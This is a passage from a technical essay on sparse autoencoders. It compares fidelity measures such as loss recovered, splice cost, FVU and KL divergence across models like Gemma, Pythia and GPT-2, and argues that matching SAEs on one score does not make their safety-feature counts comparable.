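| 20 | 27.8 | 3.03 | 19.6 | 0.486 | 97.2% |

Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so assigning them all equal probability would give a loss of about 12.5 nats. Zeroing the residual stream gives a higher loss than that at all three layers, because the later layers were never trained on such an input and make confident, wrong predictions. A loss recovered of 0% therefore corresponds to a loss well above that of uniform guessing, and an SAE gets most of its score just for avoiding the damage that zeroing does. At layer 13, an SAE that added a full nat to the loss, cutting the typical probability of the right token to a little over a third of its value, would still score 96.4%.

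The gap between the zeroed and intact loss is 13.6 nats at layer 6 of Gemma-7B and 27.8 nats at layer 13. If GPT-4's gap is in that range, the missing 1.8% would mean that splicing in the autoencoder raises the loss by 0.25 to 0.5 nats.

An increase of that size can undo most of a model's training, because loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces, a different technique from an SAE, and then ran the model with only some of the pieces. The intact model had a loss of 2.71. A loss of 2.72 corresponded to 82% of its training compute, 2.84 to 27%, 2.94 to 12%, and 3.02 to 8%. The first increase of 0.01 nats was therefore equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute, while the increase from 2.94 to 3.02, eight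 times as large, was equivalent to losing only another 4%.

The 10% figure for GPT-4 refers to training compute, not to the share of GPT-4's features or abilities that the SAE captured. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can do much more than a tenth of what GPT-4 can do. But for anyone counting safety-related features, 10% is the more worrying of the two numbers. If the abilities that make a model dangerous are among the last that training produces, the weaker model could lack exactly those abilities.

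### The baseline moves

Loss recovered isn't useful for matching SAEs because zeroing activations does different amounts of damage in different places, even within one model. In the Gemma-7B results, the SAE at layer 13 increases the loss by 25% more nats than the one at layer 6, yet it has the higher loss recovered, at 98.7%, because zeroing does twice as much damage at layer 13. To reach 98.7%, an SAE at layer 6 could add no more than 0.175 nats, about half of what the SAE at layer 13 adds.

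The differences are larger still between the residual stream and the blocks that write to it. Lieberum and colleagues note that earlier layers communicate with later ones only through the residual stream, whereas a single attention or feed-forward block adds only a small part of it. In one feed-forward block of Pythia-2.8B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that zeroing the output raised the loss only from 1.970 to 2.010. An SAE that raised it to 1.978 therefore recovered just 80% of that increase, despite adding only 0.008 nats to the loss.

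Here the raw splice cost makes the SAE look better than it is. An SAE at that block that always output zero would raise the loss by only 0.04 nats, far less than any of the three Gemma-7B SAEs above. A low splice cost means little unless we know how much the model's loss depends on the activation. Loss recovered, despite its faults, is an attempt to account for that.

One alternative keeps the formula but changes the baseline. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces activations with their average instead of with zeros, on the grounds that this keeps the model closer to the inputs it normally receives. Using the average raises the loss less than using zeros, so the same autoencoder gets a lower score. FVU also uses the average as its baseline.

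But replacing activations with their average also affects the models unequally. As described above, replacing even the PC1 component alone hurts Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions far more than Gemma-2-9B's. Replacing the whole activation includes that change, so an SAE for Qwen would probably get much more credit than one for Gemma just for preserving PC1.

### When the models differ

Suppose a researcher abandons baselines and matches two SAEs on splice cost, at 0.1 nats each. The damage may still be unequal, because a nat is worth more where the loss is already low. A model's loss typically falls towards a floor as its training compute $C$ grows, roughly as

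$$H = \text{floor} + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

If the intact model is $g$ nats above the floor and the splice adds $\Delta$, the share of compute recovered is

$$\left(\frac{g}{g+\Delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 0.1$ and the loss floor is 1.5 nats. If splicing in an autoencoder raises the loss by 0.1 nats, a model with a loss of 2.5 then performs like one trained with 39% of its compute, while a stronger model with a loss of 2.0 performs like one trained with only 16%. The relative increase in loss is only slightly larger for the stronger model, at 5% rather than 4%, because most of the loss it divides by is the floor, which no model can get below.

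Nats per token also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's average five, a splice cost of 0.1 nats per token is 0.025 nats per character in the first model and 0.020 in the second. Researchers can correct for this by dividing splice cost by the average number of characters per token. Relative increase needs no correction, because token length cancels.

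The compute measure accounts for diminishing returns directly, but it requires a scaling curve for each family of models. Anyone can draw one for Pythia, because its developers released checkpoints from throughout training, but most companies release only the finished model. Bushnaq and colleagues note that hardly anyone reports the measure, and the only earlier figure they knew of was the 10% for GPT-4.

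Gao and colleagues defined the measure by the compute needed to train a separate model to the same loss. Bushnaq and colleagues instead looked for the point on the model's own training curve where its loss had been the same. This takes much less compute, but it probably gives higher percentages. A model partway through training usually predicts worse than one whose developers planned for that smaller budget from the start, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run and much of the improvement comes then.

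Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that comparing the measure across models assumes that their developers used compute about equally efficiently. Many developers train small models far beyond the efficient point because small models are cheap to run. The last part of such a training run reduces the loss very little, so even a tiny increase in loss from splicing in the SAE cancels the benefit of a large share of the compute. A low percentage may then reflect how much compute the developer used more than the SAE's quality.

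Developers train chat models first to predict text and then to give good answers, and the second stage can make the models worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Their loss on those pages no longer measures how well they do their intended job, and the scaling curve from the first stage no longer applies.

All five measures are averages over the test text, so they give rare behaviour as little weight as FVU does. The choice of text can also exclude a behaviour altogether. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages throughout, which are too short to contain a long deception, and they suggest that GPT-4's most interesting behaviour may not appear in passages of this length.

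### Errors that cancel

Splice cost can also be zero when the SAE has changed the model's predictions considerably, because increases and decreases in loss cancel out. KL divergence fixes this defect. Suppose the intact model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at two positions, with the other 0.5 going to a single wrong token. With the SAE in place, the right token gets 0.3 at the first position and 0.833 at the second. The loss rises by 0.51 nats at the first and falls by 0.51 at the second, so the splice cost is zero.

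KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities with each other and ignores which token came next. In the example it is 0.09 at the first position and 0.29 at the second. It can never be negative, so an error that happens to help can't offset one that hurts. It is also better suited to chat models, since it doesn't treat the text as the right answer. (It isn't symmetric, though, so two figures are comparable only if both put the intact model in the same place in the formula.)

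If the next tokens occurred with the probabilities that the intact model gives them, the expected increase in loss from splicing in the SAE would equal the KL divergence. The further those probabilities are from the true ones, the more the two measures can differ, and an SAE can then improve the model's predictions by accident.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found loss recovered above 100% at one attention layer of Gemma-7B. The text they used differed from the model's training data, and even replacing that layer's activations with their average improved the model's predictions.

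Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, found a more regular case in diffusion language models, which start from text with some or all tokens masked and fill in the gaps over several steps. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary models. In the early layers of the diffusion models, SAEs with few active latents lowered the loss, an effect that was absent or much weaker in the ordinary models.

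Splice cost may be negative because the SAE filters out noise that the later layers would otherwise have to deal with. Whatever the cause, a perfect reconstruction would have a splice cost of zero, so a negative value means that the SAE has changed what the model computes. A matching rule that treats lower as better would reward that change.

It makes little sense to match a diffusion language model with a next-token model on the increase in loss from splicing in their autoencoders, because a nat of loss is a different quantity in each. The diffusion loss covers only the masked tokens and gives more weight to texts in which few tokens are masked.

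### Equal loss from different latents

Even if all these problems were solved and two SAEs did equal damage to their models' predictions, their feature counts would be comparable only if equal damage implied similar dictionaries. SAEs trained directly on the model's outputs provide a good test of whether it does.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) argues that standard training has the wrong goal, because squared error favours capturing what varies most in the activations over what the model uses. Its end-to-end SAEs are instead trained to minimise the KL divergence plus the usual sparsity penalty. During training, each reconstruction passes through the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed.

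An SAE trained this way might lead the model to the right predictions through unusual activations in the later layers. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a third kind, with an extra penalty when activations in later layers differ from those of the intact model. They compared the three kinds on GPT-2 small. Every SAE began with 46,080 latents, and they counted a latent as live if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

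| Layer | Training | Active latents | Live latents | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end with later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At layer 2, splicing in the standard SAE raises the model's loss by almost the same amount as splicing in the third kind, but the standard SAE has 2.3 times as many live latents. If the same share of each one's live latents were labeled as safety features, the two safety-feature counts would differ by a factor of 2.3, even though the model, layer, initial width and loss are the same or nearly the same.

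The latents also point in different directions. At layer 6, many latents of the plain end-to-end SAE had no close counterpart in the standard SAE. The third kind was more similar to the standard SAE overall, but also had a group of latents with no close match. The standard SAE's latents were more tightly clustered, which suggests more feature splitting and may partly explain why it has more of them. The standard SAE also accurately represented at least one direction that had little effect on the model's predictions, which the third kind left out.

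The plain end-to-end SAEs gave equally good final predictions, but the activations they produced in every later layer were much further from the intact model's. Two of them trained from different random starts also learned quite different latents, so fixing the model, the training method and the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE does not determine what the dictionary contains.

Standard SAEs were more consistent in this experiment. Paulo and Belrose found low overlap with TopK SAEs, but they observed better agreement between runs with the older design, which penalizes activity. Braun and colleagues used that older design.

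A defender of matching could reply that nobody would compare a standard SAE with an end-to-end one, and that both SAEs should come from the same training method. This rule is sensible and removes the most extreme cases, but anyone who adopts it concedes that equal loss is not sufficient by itself.

Later work suggests that a brief change of training objective can substantially reduce the loss an SAE adds to its model. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the standard way on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, then switched to a combined objective of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE by 20% to 50%, about as much as using the combined objective throughout. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of this gain. Karvonen concludes that a large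 part of the loss added by standard SAEs comes from a single error that is easy to correct.

The lower loss did not reliably produce better latents. On SAEBench, a set of tests that measure, among other things, how well latents isolate known concepts, the fine-tuned SAEs improved on some tests and got worse on others. SAEs trained with the combined objective throughout had similar losses to the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several tests. The training procedure may explain part of this difference, because end-to-end training has to process whole passages in order, while standard training can shuffle activations from many passages together.

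Karvonen also compared fine-tuning on KL divergence alone with fine-tuning on both objectives. Both gave virtually the same loss, but the squared error was much worse with KL divergence alone. Two SAEs can therefore match on loss but differ greatly in variance explained.

Researchers can also adapt the language model to the SAE. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) left the SAE unchanged and trained small additions to the language model's weights so that the model worked better with the SAE's reconstructions. According to Karvonen, this gives gains similar to those of end-to-end training. The adapted model differs slightly from the original, and splicing in the SAE now raises its loss by less, but the dictionary is unchanged, and so is any count of safety-related latents in it.

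## Do the two measures put models in the same order?

Delisle and Tan measured both in nine models, and the two orders differ. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU and the lowest splice cost, at 0.080 nats. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU and the second-highest splice cost, at 0.176 nats. Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest total FVU, the highest content FVU and the sixth-lowest splice cost.

These are the same SAEs as in the earlier comparison. The table ranks the models from 1 (lowest) to 9 (highest) on each measure. The last two columns give the squared difference between a model's rank on splice cost and its rank on each version of FVU.

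| Subject model | Splice cost (nats) | Cost rank | Total FVU rank | Content FVU rank | $d^2$, total | $d^2$, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0804 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 64 | 16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0805 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0886 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0893 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1081 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.1155 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 25 | 9 |
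| Pythia-160M | 0.1593 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.1758 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.2381 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Sum | | | | | 130 | 102 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ items without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

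With nine models, the denominator is 9 × 80 = 720. Total FVU and splice cost have a correlation of 1 − 780/720 = −0.08. For content FVU the figure is 1 − 612/720 = 0.15. (The two versions of FVU don't agree with each other either. Their correlation is −0.33.)

With only nine points, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce a figure of 0.15. Small changes also move the results. The two lowest splice costs differ by only 0.0001 nats, and swapping their order would change the correlation of −0.08 to 0.03. Leaving out Pythia-70M would raise the correlation for content FVU from 0.15 to 0.48. Dividing each splice cost by the model's own loss gives 0.47 for content FVU and −0.17 for total FVU.

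The data have other limits. The splice costs come from one training run per model and about 18,000 predictions, and were measured on different text from the FVU figures. All the SAEs were trained with one recipe on only five million distinct tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their largest GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion. SAEs trained for longer might rank in a different order. Content FVU may well be related to splice cost across models, but this evidence is not enough to predict one from the other.

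Individual pairs of models are more informative than the correlations. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, and their SAEs have the same width and are at the same layer. The two models predict the test text about equally well, with losses of 3.96 and 3.95 nats, and they split it into almost the same number of tokens, so their per-token losses are nearly comparable. Their content FVUs are also close, at 0.141 and 0.149. Yet splicing in the SAE raises Pythia-160M's loss by twice as much as GPT-2's.

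Total FVU does separate this pair by a factor of 2.3, but this is probably luck. The gap arises almost entirely because PC1 holds less of the variance in Pythia-160M. Total FVU also differs by a factor of 15 between GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, even though their splice costs are nearly equal.

### Why errors of equal size can have unequal costs

If the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ at a token is small, splicing in the reconstruction there changes the model's loss by approximately

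$$\Delta H \approx g\cdot(\hat{x} - x) = -\,g\cdot e,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises per unit of movement along each coordinate. FVU depends on the length of $e$. The loss also depends on where $e$ points.

Suppose activations vary along two directions, A and B, with variance 9 along A and 1 along B. One SAE reconstructs B perfectly but is off by 1 along A at every token, and another does the reverse. Both have a mean squared error of 1 and an FVU of 1/10. If the loss gradient at some token has a size of 0.02 nats per unit along A and 0.5 along B, the first SAE's error changes the loss by 0.02 nats and the second's by 0.5, 25 times as much.

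The second SAE does no better along B than always predicting the average. If B is the direction that encodes information about a threat, its reconstruction loses that information completely, even though its FVU is no worse than the first SAE's.

On a single token the change can go either way, since an error in the opposite direction would lower the loss by the same amount. Over many tokens these rises and falls partly cancel. Much of what remains comes from curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends upwards as the activation moves away from its true value. Let $v_i$ be the variance along direction $i$, $f_i$ the share of it that the SAE misses, and $s_i$ the curvature. If the rises and falls cancel completely and directions don't interact, then

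$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i v_i f_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad \text{splice cost} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i\, v_i f_i.$$

FVU weights each missed share by the variance along that direction. Splice cost multiplies this weight by the model's sensitivity to the direction. If the sensitivity were the same in every direction, the two measures would be proportional, but the constant linking them, $\tfrac{1}{2}s\sum_i v_i$, would still depend on the subject model. FVU and splice cost could therefore be exactly proportional within each of two models and still rank the two models' SAEs differently.

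This exchange rate, splice cost divided by content FVU, differs across the nine models. It is about 0.0035 nats per percentage point of content missed in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.0057 in GPT-2, 0.011 in Pythia-160M and 0.016 in Pythia-70M. The highest rate is about 4.5 times the lowest. With total FVU, the highest is about 260 times the lowest, so removing PC1 brings the two measures much closer to proportional, even though the rank correlation barely changes. Content FVU and splice cost each vary only about threefold across these models, so a 4.5-fold spread in the exchange rate is enough to make their rankings disagree.

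Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a related result about linear readouts, which predict some property of the text from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The proof constructs two reconstructions of the same activations, with the same squared error and one active latent per example. Each preserves a readout that the other damages. The average damage across readouts is also the same, so it does not distinguish the two reconstructions either.

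Something similar happens in a real model, GPT-2 small, on which Deshpande trained pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents each. One SAE in each pair had the usual objective, and the other had an added penalty for damaging readouts. Their squared reconstruction errors matched to within a third of a percent, yet the second SAE did 10.6% to 11.4% less damage to readouts on average. It also passed a test for being no worse than the first at preserving the model's predictions on ordinary text. But it did worse on a task in which the model must predict which of two people already named comes next in a sentence.

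### Are an SAE's errors worse than random ones?

If a model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others, the effect of an SAE's error depends on its direction as well as its size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions of GPT-2 activations with random points at the same distance from the original activations. At every layer of the residual stream, the reconstructions raised the loss and the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The SAEs' errors seemed to lie in the directions to which the model is most sensitive. If so, lowering the squared error might do little to make an SAE more faithful to its model.

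The random baseline was the weak point because it treated all directions alike. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a model may make little use of directions along which its activations vary little. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to uniformly random directions than to random directions with the mean and covariance of real activations.

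*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then repeated Gurnee's test with two better baselines. One was the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and the other was the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. Errors in these directions generally did about as much damage as SAE errors of the same length. The match was closest at layer 6, where it held for SAEs with various numbers of active latents.

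Most of the original gap seems to come from the baseline, but Lee and Heimersheim report considerable variation between layers and leave its cause open. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* therefore goes a little too far in describing the excess damage as having disappeared in the follow-up work. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) adds evidence that GPT-2 reacts more strongly to a push towards an activation it actually produces than to a push in a random direction.

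This partly supports the use of FVU. In GPT-2, errors spread like the natural variation of activations do more damage than errors spread evenly, so the directions with more variance tend to be the ones the model uses. Variance is therefore a guide to sensitivity, but only a rough one, because Gurnee's original measurements still stand. Two errors of the same length in the same model can differ severalfold in the damage they do.

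Training can also make errors point in directions that do little harm. Lee and Heimersheim took the errors of standard and end-to-end SAEs at layer 6 and rescaled each one to a range of lengths. For standard SAEs, the damage grew with length much as it did for the covariance-matched baseline. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 units apart on average. For end-to-end SAEs, the damage stayed low until the error was about 50 units long, then rose sharply. The formulas above hold only for small errors, so they may not predict this sudden rise.

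### Agreement within one model

Inside a single model the two measures can agree very well. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 small, always with 128 active latents. Mean squared error followed a clean power law with both KL divergence and the increase in loss, so that

$$\text{splice cost} \approx a\,(\text{mean squared error})^{b}$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Anyone choosing among these SAEs would rank them identically on either measure, and could estimate the splice cost of a new width from its squared error.

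Delisle and Tan's results are consistent with this. Their bypass method, which keeps PC1 out of the SAE, lowered both content FVU and splice cost in all nine models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, content FVU fell by 34% and splice cost by 44%. They also trained three versions of the JumpReLU design on GPT-2, with content FVUs of 0.120, 0.140 and 0.163. The spliced losses were in the same order, at 4.086, 4.099 and 4.126 nats, although the number of active latents also differed somewhat.

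The direction of change was more consistent than its size. In Pythia-1.4B, bypass lowered content FVU by 1.6% and splice cost by 10.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered content FVU by 4.9% and splice cost by 3.2%. The sizes may differ partly because bypass gives the model PC1 exactly, which can reduce the loss without affecting content FVU.

The relation between squared error and loss changes with the SAE's training recipe. Gao and colleagues found that at the same squared error and sparsity, TopK SAEs raised the language model's loss less than SAEs with other activation functions. The relation also broke down when they changed the number of active latents after training. Allowing many more latents than the SAE had trained with made the squared error substantially worse but had a milder effect on the loss.

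Sparsity matters even when each SAE keeps its original setting. In the stretching experiment, errors of the same length did more damage when they came from standard SAEs with fewer active latents. Two SAEs with the same design, trained on the same model, could therefore have equal FVU but do different amounts of damage when spliced into it, because one uses 30 latents per token and the other uses 100. The power law holds only across SAEs that share a model, training method and sparsity.

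### Fidelity and the effects of latents

Neither measure was designed to show whether the latents themselves are a good guide to behaviour. People who count latents usually hope that each has its own effect, so that a model's tendency to deceive, for example, is roughly the sum of the effects of its deception latents. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests how far such sums can be trusted.

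For each prompt they took the most active latents (16 in the main experiments), removed many subsets of them from the activation, and recorded how strongly the language model still favoured a particular answer. They then fitted a model that gives each latent a fixed effect and adds the effects up. On subsets held back from the fitting, they checked how often this sum predicted the wrong direction of change. They also checked how far the subset predicted to be best fell short of the actual best one.

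One comparison covers six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B, with 1,800 measurements for each of three behaviours: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and the task described earlier involving two named people. If better reconstruction made the combined effects of latents easier to predict, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) should have risen with both kinds of mistake. However, the rank correlations between FVU and the mistakes ranged from −0.114 to 0.028, while those for a direct measure of how far the effects depart from simple addition ranged from 0.199 to 0.430.

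The contrast is weaker evidence against FVU than it seems. Ma and colleagues left the reconstruction error in place whichever latents they removed, so their experiment barely tests how much that error matters to the model. They also calculated the departure from addition on the same held-back subsets as the mistakes, which makes some correlation between the two likely. But the result does show that, for these three behaviours at this one layer, a low FVU did not guarantee that the latents were separate parts whose effects can be added up.

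### Matching on one measure or the other

Within one model, FVU can serve as a quick substitute for splice cost if the recipe and sparsity stay fixed, but it can't across models. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models, only Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B come within about a tenth of each other on both content FVU and splice cost. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M match well on content FVU but poorly on splice cost, while GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B match well on splice cost but poorly on content FVU.

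Choosing models from the same family doesn't reliably solve this. The four Pythia models share a basic design and differ mainly in size. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, content FVU, the share of content that the SAE misses, doubles from 11% to 23%, while the splice cost falls by 39%. A researcher could equalise content FVU by giving the larger model a better SAE, but this would probably widen the gap in splice cost, which is already lower for the larger model. To equalise splice cost, the researcher would have to give the smaller model the better SAE, although its content FVU is already lower. The two versions of the matching proposal could therefore lead to different conclusions about which model has more safety-related latents.

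## Is the same fidelity equally hard to reach in every model?

The same fidelity is probably harder to reach in some models than in others, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the Pythia family, SAEs with the same number of active latents missed more of the content in the larger models. A researcher who wants equal content FVU therefore has to use better SAEs for the larger models, and how those SAEs are improved affects the feature count.

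The difficulty of a fidelity target in a given model is the dictionary width $n$, active latents per token $k$, and training tokens needed to reach it. Each can partly replace the others, so difficulty isn't a single number. Model B is clearly harder than model A if every combination that reaches the target in B also reaches it in A, and some combinations that work in A fail in B. Otherwise, B might need a wider dictionary but fewer active latents, and which model is harder depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

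### One score, many dictionaries

The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs shows how width and active latents trade against each other. For any fixed $k$, the formula given earlier reduces to

$$L = A\,n^{-a} + E,$$

with $\ln A = -0.50 + 0.26\ln k$, $a = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k$ and $E = e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$. Here $E$ is the irreducible part of the error. Solving for the width gives

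$$\ln n = \frac{\ln A - \ln(L - E)}{a}.$$

Take a target error of 0.30. With 32 active latents, $\ln k = 3.466$, and the steps are:

1. $\ln A = -0.50 + 0.901 = 0.401$
2. $a = 0.017 + 0.146 = 0.163$
3. $E = e^{-1.615} = 0.199$
4. $L - E = 0.101$, whose logarithm is −2.292
5. $\ln n = (0.401 + 2.292)/0.1626 = 16.57$, so $n$ is about 15.7 million

With 128 active latents, the same steps give $\ln n = (0.762 + 2.094)/0.2208 = 12.94$, so $n$ is about 415,000 latents. The table also includes an intermediate sparsity and a stricter target.

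| | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible part $E$ | 0.199 | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Exponent $a$ | 0.163 | 0.192 | 0.221 |
| Width for an error of 0.30 | 15.7 million | 1.9 million | 0.41 million |
| Width for an error of 0.25 | 1 billion | 40 million | 4.4 million |

An error of 0.19 is out of reach at $k = 32$, because the irreducible error alone is larger. At $k = 128$, reaching it would take around 10 billion latents according to the formula, over 600 times as many as in the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained.

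These widths are rough. Rounding in the published coefficients alone means that the 15.7 million could be anywhere from 10 to 25 million, and the 415,000 anywhere from 300,000 to 600,000. Gao and colleagues also lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE until it stopped improving, so they left it out of the series of converged SAEs, and the formula's estimate at that width is an extrapolation. These uncertainties are far too small to explain the 38-fold difference between the two widths.

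So dictionaries of 0.4 million, 2 million and 16 million latents can all reach the same fidelity score on the same model. If the same share of latents in each were relevant to safety, the largest would have 38 times as many safety features as the smallest. Fixing $k$ as well as the score determines the width within one model, but it assumes that the same $k$ suits both models being compared, and it doesn't establish how much width each one needs.

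Wider dictionaries also need more training. In the GPT-4 family, the number of tokens an SAE needed to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. At that rate, going from 0.41 million to 15.7 million latents would take about 11 times as many tokens. Compute per token also grows roughly in proportion to width, so total compute would rise about 400-fold.

### Larger models in the GPT-4 family

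The most direct evidence on model size comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs with 32 active latents on a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. SAEs for larger models needed more total latents to reach the same mean squared error, and each doubling of the total reduced the error by less.

If the exponent $a$ is smaller in the larger model, no fixed multiplier can match the two models' dictionary sizes, because the ratio between them grows as the target error gets stricter. Suppose, for illustration, that $A = 1$ in both models, with $a = 0.20$ in the smaller and $a = 0.16$ in the larger. Reducing the removable part of the error to 0.15 takes about 13,000 latents in the smaller model and 141,000 in the larger, or 11 times as many. Reducing it to 0.10 takes 100,000 and 1.8 million, or 18 times as many.

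This experiment rules out several mundane explanations. The models had similar training, and the SAEs were five-sixths of the way through each model. The errors were measured on activations rescaled token by token, so massive activations probably aren't responsible. The SAEs also seem to be from the series that Gao and colleagues trained to convergence, in which case undertraining isn't responsible either.

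A remaining confound is that larger models usually have longer activation vectors, so 32 active latents are fewer relative to the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, so holding $k$ at 32 may make reconstruction harder in a larger model for that reason alone.

### Two Pythia models

A research log from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, compares two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Its author trained 36 TopK SAEs on 10 million tokens each, using six values of $k$ at each of three depths in both models. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, or 16,384 for Pythia-70M and 32,768 for Pythia-410M.

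The loss score in the log reflects damage to predictions, and equals 1 minus the relative increase in loss when the SAE is spliced in. A score of 1 means no damage, and 0 means the loss doubled. In the middle layer with 8 active latents, the larger model's SAE explained 96.1% of the variance, compared with 80.7% for the smaller model's. But splicing in the SAE raised the loss by 76.5% in the larger model and 66% in the smaller one.

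The same pattern held at every sparsity in the middle layer:

| From Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M | $k = 8$ | $k = 16$ | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ | $k = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in variance explained (percentage points) | 15.4 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Fall in loss score | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.037 |

Variance explained is higher for the larger model because its activations vary much more. With 8 active latents, its squared error per token is 3.7 times the smaller model's, but its activation variance is 18 times as large. Most of that variance lies along PC1. The participation ratio, which measures how many directions share the variance, is 1.18 in the log for the larger model's middle layer, which implies that PC1 holds about 92% of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 well, it misses about half of the variance outside PC1. For the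 smaller model, where the participation ratio is 4.0, the same reasoning gives a missed share of at most 39%. The larger model therefore no longer looks easier to reconstruct when PC1 is excluded.

The author also worked out how many active latents each model needs for a given loss score, by interpolating between the values of $k$:

| Target loss score | Layer | Latents needed, Pythia-70M | Latents needed, Pythia-410M | Larger ÷ smaller |
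|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Early | 41 | 55 | 1.36 |
| 0.85 | Middle | 71 | 98 | 1.38 |
| 0.90 | Early | 62 | 107 | 1.72 |
| 0.90 | Middle | 117 | 188 | 1.61 |

On these figures, the larger model needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as many active latents as the smaller one, even though its dictionary is twice as wide. But the target is also stricter for the larger model, because a score of 0.90 allows a 10% increase in loss, and 10% of a lower loss is fewer nats. The larger model's activations also have twice as many dimensions, 1,024 compared with 512, and it needs fewer active latents per dimension. In the last row, it needs 18 per 100 dimensions, while the smaller model needs 23.

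A more serious problem is that 10 million tokens were too few to train the SAEs. With 32 active latents, only 62% of the smaller model's latents and 50% of the larger's ever fired on the test text. Retraining both middle-layer SAEs at this sparsity on 100 million tokens raised this to about 94% in each. The increase in loss fell from 27% to 10% in the smaller model and from 29% to 8% in the larger, so the larger model went from being the harder one to reconstruct to the easier one.

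This check covers only one sparsity. The original gap was widest at 8 active latents, where the author retrained only the smaller model's SAE. Training it on 50 million tokens raised its loss score from 0.34 to 0.67, a gain about three times the original difference of 0.106 between the models. Until someone retrains the larger model's SAE in the same way, the result at 8 active latents is hard to interpret. The ratios in the table above are also hard to interpret, because they all come from the short training runs.

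The log has other limits, most of which its author lists. Each setting has only one training run. A third model, Pythia-160M, appears only at the middle layer, where the loss score fell steadily with model size at 8 and 16 active latents but not at 32 or 64. The confidence intervals in that three-model comparison overlap for every pair of models at every sparsity. The comparison of late layers is unsound because the smaller model's late layer is its last and the larger model's isn't. The log is also one person's work, and nobody appears to have replicated it. Still, it shows that an apparent effect of model size can vanish when the SAEs get enough training.

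### Do larger models ever reconstruct better?

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite trend in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*. They compared three public SAEs, for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, and report that reconstruction was better for larger language models. On prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements, the mean squared error was in the hundreds for Pythia-70M, around 50 for GPT-2 and around 40 for Gemma.

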